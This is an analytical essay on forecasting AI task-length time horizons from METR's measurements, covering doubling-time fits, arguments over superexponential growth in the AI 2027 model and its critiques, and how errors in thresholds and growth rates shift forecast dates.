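According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates, as they are for the longest tasks in version 1.1. The main obstacle to measuring them is cost. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to attempt one.

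A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At METR's minimum rate, those hours would cost $160,000, so the larger figure assumes much more expensive specialists. Neither figure allows for failed attempts. People succeeded in only about half of their attempts at METR's original longer tasks, so two successful baselines may require four attempts.

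For tasks that take a working year, the same design would need 200,000 hours, or a hundred people for a year. The results would also come too late, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in the year it takes to time one such task. Test designers therefore have to guess the lengths of very long tasks. Barry found that researchers' guesses usually fall within a factor of four of the true length, but that finding comes from tasks short enough for METR to have timed people on them.

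### The doubling time and the starting year

The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that the horizon keeps doubling at its past pace. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted systems released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also decided against a logistic trend, which eventually levels off. Growth had shown no sign of slowing, and when only the early part of a logistic curve is available, small differences in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to fit a logistic trend, but it does not rule out a ceiling.

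The estimated pace depends on where the fit begins. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling about every seven months and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, though they had only six data points for that period. The table compares their figure with METR's later ones and shows how long a 27-hour horizon would become after three years at each rate.

| Fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 27 hours becomes, in three years |
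|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite, systems since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 1,100 hours |
| Version 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1,300 hours |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 8,900 hours |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 140,000 hours |
| November 2026 tasks | about 110 days | 10-fold | 27,000 hours |

In version 1.1, moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 changes the three-year forecast by a factor of about a hundred. By comparison, ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. METR's November doubling time is longer than the 89 days it had calculated in January for systems released since 2024, so the headline figures of seven months, then about four, then 3.6 are not evidence of a steady acceleration.

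A doubling time estimated over a short window can change a lot with the choice of a single system. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes. The doubling time was about 180 days measured from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on the original suite. It was only about 100 days measured from GPT-4o, released six months later with a horizon of 9.2 minutes, because the horizon had hardly grown in between. This may partly explain why *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, while METR's fit through both years on the same suite gave 109 days.

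The trend also depends on which systems are included. Malo and colleagues followed METR in leaving out any system with an estimate above 16 hours, and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 (interval 102 to 154 days). This rule is sensible because METR calls those estimates unreliable, but it slightly flattens the trend line by dropping systems near the limit that happened to score high and keeping those that happened to score low.

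### Why progress sped up

To find out whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI tested eight growth curves on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared the predictions with the results of the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. For METR's horizon, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted worse than curves that sped up. (Epoch used the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line there means steady doubling.)

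The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other line. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

A forecaster needs to separate the jump from the faster slope, because only the slope continues. METR's horizons suggest both were present. On version 1.1, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 2.6 months. It then doubled about every 4.4 months to reach 27 hours in November 2026, which is slower but still much faster than the old seven-month pace. This comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from different tasks.

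The machine-learning problems on which Epoch found no acceleration come from the WeirdML benchmark. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results on that benchmark into horizons, using language models' estimates of how long the tasks would take people. These horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026, and one curve fits the whole period well. This agrees with Epoch's result, but both analyses use the same benchmark, so they count as only one exception.

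The argument that the fast pace is temporary is based on reinforcement learning, which companies use to train reasoning models. It took up a small part of their computing budgets at first, so they could increase it very quickly. When it uses 1% of a company's training budget, the company can do ten times as much of it with 9% more computing power, but when it uses half, a tenfold increase requires five and a half times as much computing power in total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted on this basis that progress would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Even then, two years at twice the old pace would have left horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

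Toby Ord has suggested a different cause for the same slowdown. If recent gains came mainly from letting systems use more computing power on each task, they will end when adding more becomes too expensive. Greenblatt disputes this account. Epoch's data cannot separate the two causes, because companies expanded reinforcement learning, computing power per task and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

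A commenter on the post thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% horizons. These had stagnated after GPT-4, shot up as companies scaled reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. Another pointed out that Opus 4.6 looked like a leap at 50% but lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%. However, failures on short tasks pulled its 80% horizon down, so this is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seems.

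There are also reasons to expect the pace to last. Better scaffolds, progress on systems that keep learning after their training, or AI that speeds up its developers' own research could each sustain it as gains from reinforcement learning run out. The post's author accepted that progress might even speed up. By November, METR's doubling time was 3.6 months, with no sign of the predicted slowdown. That counts against the view that the faster pace is temporary, but the author did not expect a full return to the old pace until 2027, and METR had changed its tasks.

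### How trend-based forecasts have done

The most systematic check of predictions based on METR's trend is by Malo and colleagues. Their line from before February 2025 was too low for all eight later systems, by a median factor of 3.6. These misses are largely not independent, because a single speedup in 2024 would put every later system above the line. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, a factor of 3.6 is about 13 months of progress.

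Other expectations were too high. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning could produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. By then, companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, without a very large jump in capability.

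In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In March, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

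The January forecast has been more accurate than the revised one. With only weeks of the year left, METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours, close to Cotra's original median and about a quarter of the revised guess. Noise in the result for Opus 4.6 may explain much of the gap between the revised guess and the November figure. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, 27 hours in November implies about five or six hours in February, near the bottom of the interval METR had published for that system. Cotra had warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, but also gave weight to agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Those projects had very precise specifications, and Cotra thought horizons on such work were already above 100 hours. The November tasks may also differ enough from the earlier ones to lower the result.

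At Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5-month doubling time, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 would grow to a little over two hours by April 2026. Malo and colleagues list 3.1 hours for a system released that month, though its 50% horizon was above METR's 16-hour limit. The forecasts that came closest used the recent pace or leaned towards it. Forecasts from the long-run trend were too low and forecasts of a sudden leap were too high, each by a factor of three or four. All of these forecasts were for dates less than two years ahead.

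Forecasts of how AI performs at work have been much less accurate. Naam says forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate", but calculates that the 80% horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have found inside their own companies. Most of that gap comes from the difference between test tasks and real assignments, so it would have remained even if the scenario had forecast METR's results correctly.

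### How far a trend can be extended

The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has, follows from a simple argument. Suppose the present is a random moment in the trend's lifetime. If the trend has run for A years, then

chance that it lasts at least T more years = A ÷ (A + T)

When T equals A, the chance is one half. METR's trend since 2019 is nearly eight years old, so it has an even chance of continuing into 2034. The faster pace since the start of 2024 is less than three years old and has only an even chance of lasting until late 2029. The rule's result therefore also depends on the starting year, since the same measurements support a long extrapolation at the slow pace and a much shorter one at the fast pace.

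A threshold of one working year is nearly nine doublings above an 80% horizon of five hours, and would take about two years and seven months to reach at the November pace. By the formula, the fast pace has a 53% chance of lasting that long. Lifland's threshold of 125 years would take nearly five years to reach, and the chance of the pace lasting that long is 38%. If the pace fell back earlier, the horizon could still reach either threshold, but later.

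The rule uses only the trend's age, so any knowledge of what drives the trend should override it. *METR Time Horizons* points to one such cause, the rapidly growing number of chips that AI companies have been buying. After 2030, growth at that rate would cost trillions of dollars. A forecaster who thinks that chips drive the trend should expect it to slow around then, however long it has lasted. The rule also covers only calendar time, so it gives no reason to think that difficulty will keep rising with task length as it has among shorter tasks.

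### What longer tasks could show

Longer tasks would help METR distinguish between the competing growth rates. After a year, doubling times of 3.6 months and seven months give horizons that differ by a factor of three. A confidence interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 could easily contain both. With enough hard tasks in the suite, one year's results might show which rate fits better.

Forecasters could also check whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that benchmark developers publish plots of difficulty against human time alongside their horizons, especially as they add longer tasks. If the plot were flat between 30 and 100 hours, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, forecasters would know not to read a leap in the horizon as a new trend.

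Lee expected the new tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours to extend the benchmark's useful life by at least a couple of years, but at the November pace, horizons would grow from 30 hours to 160 in less than nine months. Even perfect measurements up to 160 hours would not show which horizon an Automated Coder needs, because that depends on the work at AI companies.

It may be impossible to write genuine year-long tasks. METR does not count separable work as one long task, and Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer, so very little would qualify as a year long. Cotra suggests a possible exception, a mathematician who struggles with a single conjecture for a year before a breakthrough.

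Planning how to divide a project could itself be a long task, and Cotra guesses it might take two months for a six-month project. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need. Under this measure, a 2,000-hour project that twenty people could finish in three weeks would count as a three-week task. Forecasters would have to restate thresholds they now give in working years.

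## Whether time horizons become unbounded in finite time

Kwa and colleagues at METR expect AGI to have an infinite time horizon. They reasoned that if an AI system succeeds at least half the time on every task that human experts can complete, however long, its success rate doesn't drop below 50% at any task length, so its 50% horizon is infinite. If a company deploys such a system on some date, the horizon must pass every finite value by then. A steady exponential is finite on every date, so the long-run trend must be faster than exponential.

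The AI Futures Project gives heavy weight to superexponential growth largely because of this argument. Even if its premises are true, however, the argument doesn't show that growth would speed up before the last step. METR measures separate systems, so the exponential trend could hold until one system has a horizon of two years and its successor has an infinite one. In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, but it thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely and expects the doublings to speed up noticeably earlier. Its forecast dates depend more on that expectation than on the horizon eventually becoming infinite.

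### Whose reliability sets the standard

Some of the disagreement arises because a task's length can mean either the time people take to complete it or its intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps. An infinite horizon in the intrinsic sense would mean solving problems of unlimited difficulty, which sounds impossible for any system. Measured by human time, it means only that the AI can complete whatever people can complete. The AI Futures Project's argument is about human time.

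An AI system could match human reliability at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon on METR's measure. METR's logistic curve for its contractors gives them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task and about a 7% chance on a task of one working month. An AI system with the same success rates would also have a horizon of 98 minutes.

Ignoring failed human attempts also has an odd effect, which Daniel Filan described on AXRP. If only one person in 10,000 can do a kind of task, and that person needs an hour, METR would count it as a one-hour task. An AI system that succeeds at such tasks 30% of the time is 3,000 times as likely to succeed as a randomly chosen person, but its 50% horizon is less than an hour.

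An infinite 50% horizon therefore requires more than parity with people, because the AI's success rate must never fall below 50%, however long the task. The AI Futures Project makes this easier to imagine by redefining success. The AI must finish as quickly as a typical engineer at the company who does similar work, using a proportionate share of the computing power. Lifland assumes that the engineer always finishes eventually, so the AI's success rate is its chance of keeping up with the engineer. The AI also gets more time and computing power for longer tasks.

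The AI Futures Project considers three ways that task length might affect the success rate of an AI that is better than people at long projects. The success rate might rise as tasks get longer, fall but level off above 80%, or drop below 80% only on extremely long tasks. The 80% time horizon would be finite in the third case, which the AI Futures Project thinks is substantially less likely than the others but still possible.

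Lifland explored this by imagining human coders sped up 100 times. In the time allowed for one attempt, they could make 100. If each attempt has a chance q of succeeding, and they can tell when they have succeeded, then

chance of success = 1 − (1 − q)^100

This is at least 80% whenever q is at least 1.6%. With a millionfold speed-up, a q of 1.6 in a million is enough. The exercise made Lifland more confident that horizons will become infinite.

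METR's fitted curve for people suggests that the horizon stays finite, because their chance of success keeps falling as tasks get longer. Extended far beyond the data, the curve falls to 1.6% at about 2,500 hours, so coders sped up 100 times would have an 80% horizon of a little over a working year. With a millionfold speed-up, the horizon would be more than ten million working years, but still finite. Whether it is actually infinite depends on whether people's chance of success eventually stops falling, and nobody has measured that. The formula also treats attempts as independent, but an AI system's repeated attempts at a task usually are not.

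### Measuring AI against people's success rates

A forecaster can drop the fixed 50% and instead look for the longest tasks on which AI is still at least as reliable as people. An analysis posted on a forum in early 2026 did this with METR's data. It described both people and AI systems with METR's logistic curve, written here as

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length in minutes)

where a is reliability on one-minute tasks and b is the loss with each doubling of length. The two curves cross at the human-relative horizon:

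log₂(human-relative horizon) = (a for AI − a for people) ÷ (b for AI − b for people)

The logarithm of the ordinary 50% horizon is a ÷ b. This horizon becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, meaning that success no longer declines with task length. The human-relative horizon becomes infinite as soon as the AI's b matches the human one, provided the AI is also more reliable on short tasks. For people, a is 2.55 and b is 0.39. For GPT-5, a is 4.1 and b is 0.58, so it is much more reliable than people on short tasks but loses that advantage as tasks get longer. Its 50% horizon is 137 minutes, but it remains more reliable than METR's contractors on tasks of up to about four and a half hours.

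Kokotajlo made a similar argument in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. An AI knows more at the start of a task, but a person makes more progress each hour. Suppose the AI has a head start of eight points and the person gains two points an hour. If the AI gains one point an hour, the person catches up after 8 hours. At 1.5 points it takes 16 hours, at 1.9 it takes 80, and at two the person never catches up. Ordinary improvement in the AI's hourly progress is therefore enough to make the catch-up time infinite.

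The human-relative horizon had been doubling every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon had been doubling every seven months over the same period. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, fitted the human-relative horizon better than an exponential did, even after a penalty for the hyperbola's extra parameter. For METR's 50% horizon, an exponential fitted better. But the comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the result was sensitive to such choices.

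METR then published results for Claude Opus 4.5, whose b of 0.40 was nearly the same as people's. The formula gave it a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million working years, compared with 440 minutes for the previous leader, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to the analysis, the new figure should not be taken literally. At that length, the curves give people and Claude the same chance of success, about four in a million. The more modest finding was that Claude had roughly caught up with METR's contractors on tasks of every length in the suite.

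Even that depends on how good the contractors were. If people succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Claude's human-relative horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. Under this stricter standard, the hyperbola reached infinity around the end of 2026, only a few months later than with the original baselines. The projected date therefore changed less than the horizons did, but it still depended on the trend being a hyperbola.

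One commenter suspected that Claude's huge horizon came from surprising failures on short tasks. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how large this effect can be. Its published horizons are 12 hours at 50% success and little more than an hour at 80%. Its success curve runs almost parallel to the human one, and the two would cross only at task lengths of hundreds of thousands of years. When Barry altered the data so that the system passed every task under 15 minutes, its curve became steeper and would cross the human curve at roughly 100 hours. A system that did better on short tasks and no worse on long ones would have a much shorter human-relative horizon, so these enormous values are weak evidence that AI has mastered long work.

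### Fitting infinitely many doublings into a finite time

If the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, all the doublings together take

d + dr + dr² + … = d ÷ (1 − r)

provided r is below 1. With METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months and an r of 0.9, the total is 36 months. The first seven doublings take a little over half of that time and the first 22 take about 90%, which leaves infinitely many for the last three and a half months. After t months the horizon is

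current horizon × (36 ÷ (36 − t))^6.58

where the exponent is ln 2 ÷ −ln r. After 36 months the formula stops making sense. The physicist who writes as titotal, the best-known critic of the *AI 2027* model, evaluated that model's version of the curve for 2030 and got a complex number. This does not rule out such a curve as an approximation before it breaks down, as titotal acknowledged.

The time until the horizon becomes infinite is very sensitive to r. With the same starting pace, it is two years if r is 0.85, six years if r is 0.95 and thirty years if r is 0.99.

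The current horizon does not appear in the sum. titotal objected that the horizon in the *AI 2027* model would therefore become infinite on the same date whether it started at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The AI Futures Project replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. In its example, a 15-minute horizon takes five months to double. If r is 0.9, a system with a one-millisecond horizon would be about 20 doublings further back, and its doubling time would be about 40 months. Its horizon would then take 29 years longer to become infinite than one starting at 15 minutes. This answers the objection, but it commits the project to the claim that past doublings took longer in the same proportion.

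### Doublings in effective compute

The AI Futures Model applies the same sum to effective compute instead of time. Suppose effective compute is growing tenfold a year and the horizon's next doubling takes 3.6 months. That doubling then takes 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If r is 0.9, all the doublings together take 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or three orders of magnitude, so the horizon becomes infinite when effective compute has grown a thousandfold.

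This again takes three years if effective compute keeps growing at the same pace, or six if growth slows to about threefold a year. Lifland told AXRP that companies cannot keep expanding their chip supply and research staff at recent rates for more than a few years, though AI that automates research could make up for this. The model treats these influences separately from r, which describes only how much easier each doubling becomes, so a trend that the project calls exponential can still grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. titotal found the label misleading, and the project clarified its description.

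The project expects some measures of capability to stay finite. For example, it expects the ECI to keep rising steadily with effective compute and eventually level off at the limits of intelligence. An infinite time horizon would then correspond to a finite ECI score. Recently, the horizon has doubled with about every five-point rise in the ECI. If each doubling took 10% fewer points than the last, starting from five, the horizon would become infinite after a 50-point rise, which would take a little over three years at the August 2026 pace. A forecaster who kept assuming five points per doubling would predict only about ten doublings over the same rise.

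### When the horizon is the inverse of an error rate

A simple model shows how a bounded quantity can produce an unbounded horizon. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and one uncorrected error ruins it. If each step has a small chance e of such an error, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to one half at

n ≈ 0.69 ÷ e

If the error rate starts at 1% and falls by 0.1 percentage points each month, the horizon starts at 69 steps and reaches 139 after five months. It is 693 steps after nine months, when the error rate is 0.1%, and infinite after ten, when the error rate is zero. The error rate falls by the same amount in the tenth month as in each earlier month.

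If e instead halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. If the error rate never falls below one step in 10,000, the horizon never passes about 6,900 steps. Like Toby Ord's half-life model, this one gives a finite 50% horizon to any system that makes uncorrectable errors at a constant rate, however low. An infinite horizon requires either no such errors or something that stops them from adding up, such as the spare attempts of the sped-up coders. Very rapid growth is therefore easy to explain with this model, but the model gives no reason to expect the error rate to reach exactly zero.

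### Where the rate of shortening comes from

The infinite endpoint implies that doublings must eventually get shorter, but not when or by how much. For that, the AI Futures Project relies on a second argument, about the skills that long projects need. People complete long projects by dividing the work, attempting a part, noticing when it has failed, and either trying again or changing the plan. These skills apply at every stage of every long project, whereas short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which AI has to learn piece by piece. *Beyond The Last Horizon* (AI Futures Project, 2025) suggests that extending the time horizon from one second to one day takes more new skills than extending it from one year to 100,000 years.

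titotal thought the opposite at least as plausible for language models, which learn from large amounts of training data. Examples and tutorials are far more common for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can often complete a week's job by following instructions, while a year's job may need someone with years of experience. Lifland acknowledges that the skills argument is hard to state in a way that is formally sound.

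In the original *AI 2027* model, r was 0.9 in every superexponential run, a value Lifland later said had seemed "roughly reasonable". For the next model, Lifland estimated how hard various steps would be without checking what r they implied. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave an r of about 0.93. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years gave about 0.7. At 0.7, a horizon whose next doubling took 3.6 months would become infinite within a year.

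No single r matches both estimates. The project kept r constant for simplicity and chose a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data poorly. Lifland's intuition was that the doublings would speed up substantially once horizons reached weeks to months. METR's longest measured horizon is still 27 hours, so most of the predicted speed-up would occur at horizons longer than any it has measured.

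METR's researchers had avoided such a forecast for this reason. In the discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's forum announcement of the original paper, one of them wrote that a superexponential forecast was too speculative for an academic paper and could not be made without "heavy reliance on priors". On AXRP, Filan told Lifland that someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well but have the horizon become infinite in 2045. Lifland said this was unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend.

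### titotal's critique and the replies

titotal's critique, published in June 2025, was mainly about this lack of support. The *AI 2027* model had given substantial weight to one particular curve, with no uncertainty about r, and titotal found neither a strong theoretical reason for it nor a good match with the data. To show how little the data settled, titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's horizons. They matched the past almost equally well. By 2030 one had become infinite and the other had reached a few months.

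The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that its reasoning was underdeveloped when it published the model. But it concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more weight, because the argument for such growth rested on the nature of long tasks rather than on the curve's fit. For the same reason, it did not count the recent acceleration as strong evidence for it. titotal thought the acceleration was either a blip or the start of a faster exponential.

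Another of titotal's criticisms exposed a bug in how the model calculated the effect of AI on research speed. Because of the bug, the model implied, when run backwards, that AI tools had slowed AI research in earlier years, and its superexponential curve missed METR's older results. Fixing it pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months and made the curve fit the past much better, though the project admitted that the good fit was partly luck. With further corrections, including some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

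titotal also noticed that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* curve had not come from the model. The project had drawn a simplified curve, meant to shorten each doubling by 15%, and later discovered that this curve had a bug as well. It apologised, and pointed out that the model's real trajectory rose more slowly in 2025, so new results had looked less favourable to its forecast than they should have. None of these corrections touches the argument for an infinite horizon. They do show that the published dates owed a good deal to errors in the model as well as to beliefs about r.

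The two sides still disagree about how to use such a model. According to titotal, people should not base major decisions on a model that lacks both strong theory and a record of successful prediction. The project replied that the alternative is to rely on intuition alone, and that using a flawed model alongside intuition is better.

### Whether a finite system can have an infinite horizon

Another physicist, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, called superexponential growth "unphysical" and argued that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon may grow from 10 years to 10,000 but will always be finite. Chess engines are far stronger than any person but still cannot solve infinitely long puzzles. A nuclear explosion grows superexponentially for an instant, then stops after releasing a finite amount of energy. Even moving n blocks by one metre would need unlimited energy if n had no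 limit.

The blocks example is a weaker objection if horizons are measured in human time, because a person also needs more time and energy to move more blocks, and the AI only has to keep up. Another commenter compared people with field mice. People can do, in a finite time, things a mouse could never do, so people already have an infinite horizon when it is measured in mouse time. But the physicist's objection still applies if performance stops improving with time. Both people and AI systems eventually run out of useful things to try, and the physicist argued that their progress on a task would slow and then reach a ceiling. Kokotajlo agreed that the toy model's straight lines were too simple, but replied that curves that flatten out gave the same qualitative result.

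The physicist also doubted that automated coding needs such long horizons. A programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software accumulates about ten years of coding, so an AI that was 80% reliable on ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Kokotajlo agreed that it was reasonable to think growth stays exponential and the threshold is lower, and noted that users of the model can choose this view by setting r to 1.

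The project has a fallback argument in case the horizon of a superhuman AI is finite but enormous. It suggests using some other method to estimate when such AI will arrive, and guessing its horizon, perhaps a million years. It argues that no exponential that fits the past would reach that horizon by then. The argument has become less convincing as the measured pace has increased. A million working years is about 29 doublings from an 80% horizon of five hours, so a steady exponential that doubles every 3.6 months would get there in 2035.

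### What the measurements can distinguish

METR's results allow a rough estimate of r, but it depends on the starting year. The time horizon doubled between 15 and 16 times in the 93 months from early 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds, to November 2026, when it reached 27 hours. If the latest doubling took 3.6 months, r is about 0.94 and the horizon would become infinite in 2031. In the 30 months after May 2024, when GPT-4o's horizon was five minutes, it doubled a little over eight times, or once every 3.6 months on average. That is the same as METR's latest doubling time, so r is 1 and the horizon never becomes infinite. The apparent shortening of doubling times in the first estimate comes from the change of pace around 2024, for which forecasters have other explanations. Both estimates also combine results from different task suites.

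New results will not settle this question quickly. With a starting horizon of 27 hours and an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, steady doubling gives a horizon of about 270 hours after one year, and an r of 0.9 gives about 390. With an interval as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, we could not distinguish these two values. After two years the predictions are about 2,700 hours and 37,000 hours, which would be easy to tell apart if anyone could measure them, but both are many times longer than the 160-hour tasks that Lee described.

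Lifland's theory also predicts that as AI systems get better at planning and correcting their mistakes, their success rate should fall less steeply with task length. Lifland told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet. METR could check this prediction sooner than the previous one, using tasks of 30 to 160 hours, but it would have to separate better results on long tasks from failures on short ones, since either can flatten the fitted curve.

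## How a misplaced threshold moves the forecast date

Nobody knows the true threshold for automated coding or how quickly the doublings will shorten, so it helps to know how many months each possible mistake would cost. On a steady trend the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed, so a forecaster who has set the threshold too low will be early by

delay = doubling time × log₂(true threshold ÷ assumed threshold)

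A tenfold error in the threshold equals 3.32 doublings. It moves the forecast date by about 12 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, and by about 23 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months. The shift is the same anywhere on the scale, so confusing one week with ten weeks moves the date as much as confusing ten years with a hundred.

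The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and shows the wait for three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months |

This calculation extends a trend to find the date when the horizon would reach a certain length. It does not forecast any milestone or show what a system with that horizon could do at work.

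An error in the doubling time moves the forecast date more when the threshold is further away. Using seven months instead of 3.6 delays the forecast by 9 months for a threshold of one working month, 21 months for a working year and 44 months for 100 working years. Making the working-year threshold 58 times longer would also add 21 months. When METR announced its original results in March 2025, it noted that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data brought the forecast for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. The best horizon was then about an hour, more than seven doublings short of a working month. It is now less than three doublings short, so the same disagreement about pace moves the date for that threshold much less.

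Errors in the current horizon shift the forecast date by the same formula as errors in the threshold, but they are usually smaller. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent systems. A factor of two is one doubling, or 3.6 months. Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon of a superhuman coder (SC) runs from one month to 1,200 years of work. That is nearly 14 doublings, or a little over four years of possible dates at the same pace, and measuring today's systems perfectly would hardly narrow that range.

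### The same error on other metrics

For an index that rises in a straight line, the delay is a simple division:

delay in years = error in points ÷ points gained per year

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at 15 points a year. At that rate, placing a milestone 10 points too low would make the forecast eight months too early. The index has recently risen about five points per doubling of the time horizon, so a 10-point error is equivalent to a fourfold error in the horizon, and a tenfold error in the horizon is equivalent to about 17 points. An error can therefore look much larger in hours than on the index, although it moves the date by about the same amount.

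How far a misplaced threshold can move the forecast date depends on how many months of progress the range of plausible thresholds spans. For coding uplift, that range is fairly narrow. The AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no speed-up, and Kokotajlo's median estimate was that this quantity doubles every five months. He thought an Automated Coder (AC) would correspond to an uplift of 20, while the project's full model gave 32 in the median case. Those thresholds are 0.7 doublings apart, or three and a half months. By contrast, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's time horizons for an AC, 1 year and 125 years, are seven doublings apart.

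### When the doublings change length

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, and the first takes d months, then n doublings take

waiting time = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

This is the finite version of the sum that gives the date when the horizon becomes infinite. The next table uses the same starting point of 27 hours and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months.

| Threshold | r = 0.95 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.85 |
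|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| One working year | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 100 working years | 35 months | 27 months | 21 months |

With steady doubling, the forecast dates for thresholds of one working year and 100 working years are 24 months apart. If each doubling instead takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r = 0.9), the gap falls to about nine months, and at r = 0.85 it falls to about six. When doublings speed up, the error from a misplaced threshold also depends on the threshold the forecaster assumed. At r = 0.9, if the threshold should have been ten times longer, the forecast is too early by eight months for an assumed threshold of one working month, five and a half months for one working year, and less than three months for 100 working years.

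The growth parameter r matters more as the threshold rises. Changing r from 1 to 0.85 moves the forecast date by about one month for a threshold of one working month, but by 25 months for a threshold of 100 working years. Someone who thinks a one-month horizon is enough can therefore almost ignore the dispute over superexponential growth. The dispute does matter if the threshold is 100 years, but there is then less reason to worry about whether the true figure is 50 years or 200.

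Two forecasters can also reach the same date from very different beliefs. A threshold of 100 working years with an r of 0.9 gives a wait of 27 months, and so does a threshold of about 2.3 working years with steady doubling.

If growth slows, the same threshold error moves the forecast date further. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the horizon's growth stays proportional to growth in computing power. It estimates the ratio from OpenAI's past systems and applies it to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply slower growth in computing power from about 2028. It projects that the slowdown will delay the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon is longer, so it covers more of the distance to any given length before growth slows.

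Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2028 and every seven months after that. It reaches a working year after 22 months, before the slowdown. If the true threshold is ten working years, the horizon reaches it after 43 months, which is 21 months later than expected. Without the slowdown, the delay would be 12 months. If the true threshold is a tenth of a working year, the milestone arrives 12 months earlier than expected. A threshold error that is equally likely in either direction therefore produces a range of dates with a long tail of late ones. The AI Futures Project similarly expects its uncertainty to grow if AI progress disappoints, because computing power and the research workforce both grow more slowly in the later years of its projections.

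### Sensitivity in published forecasts

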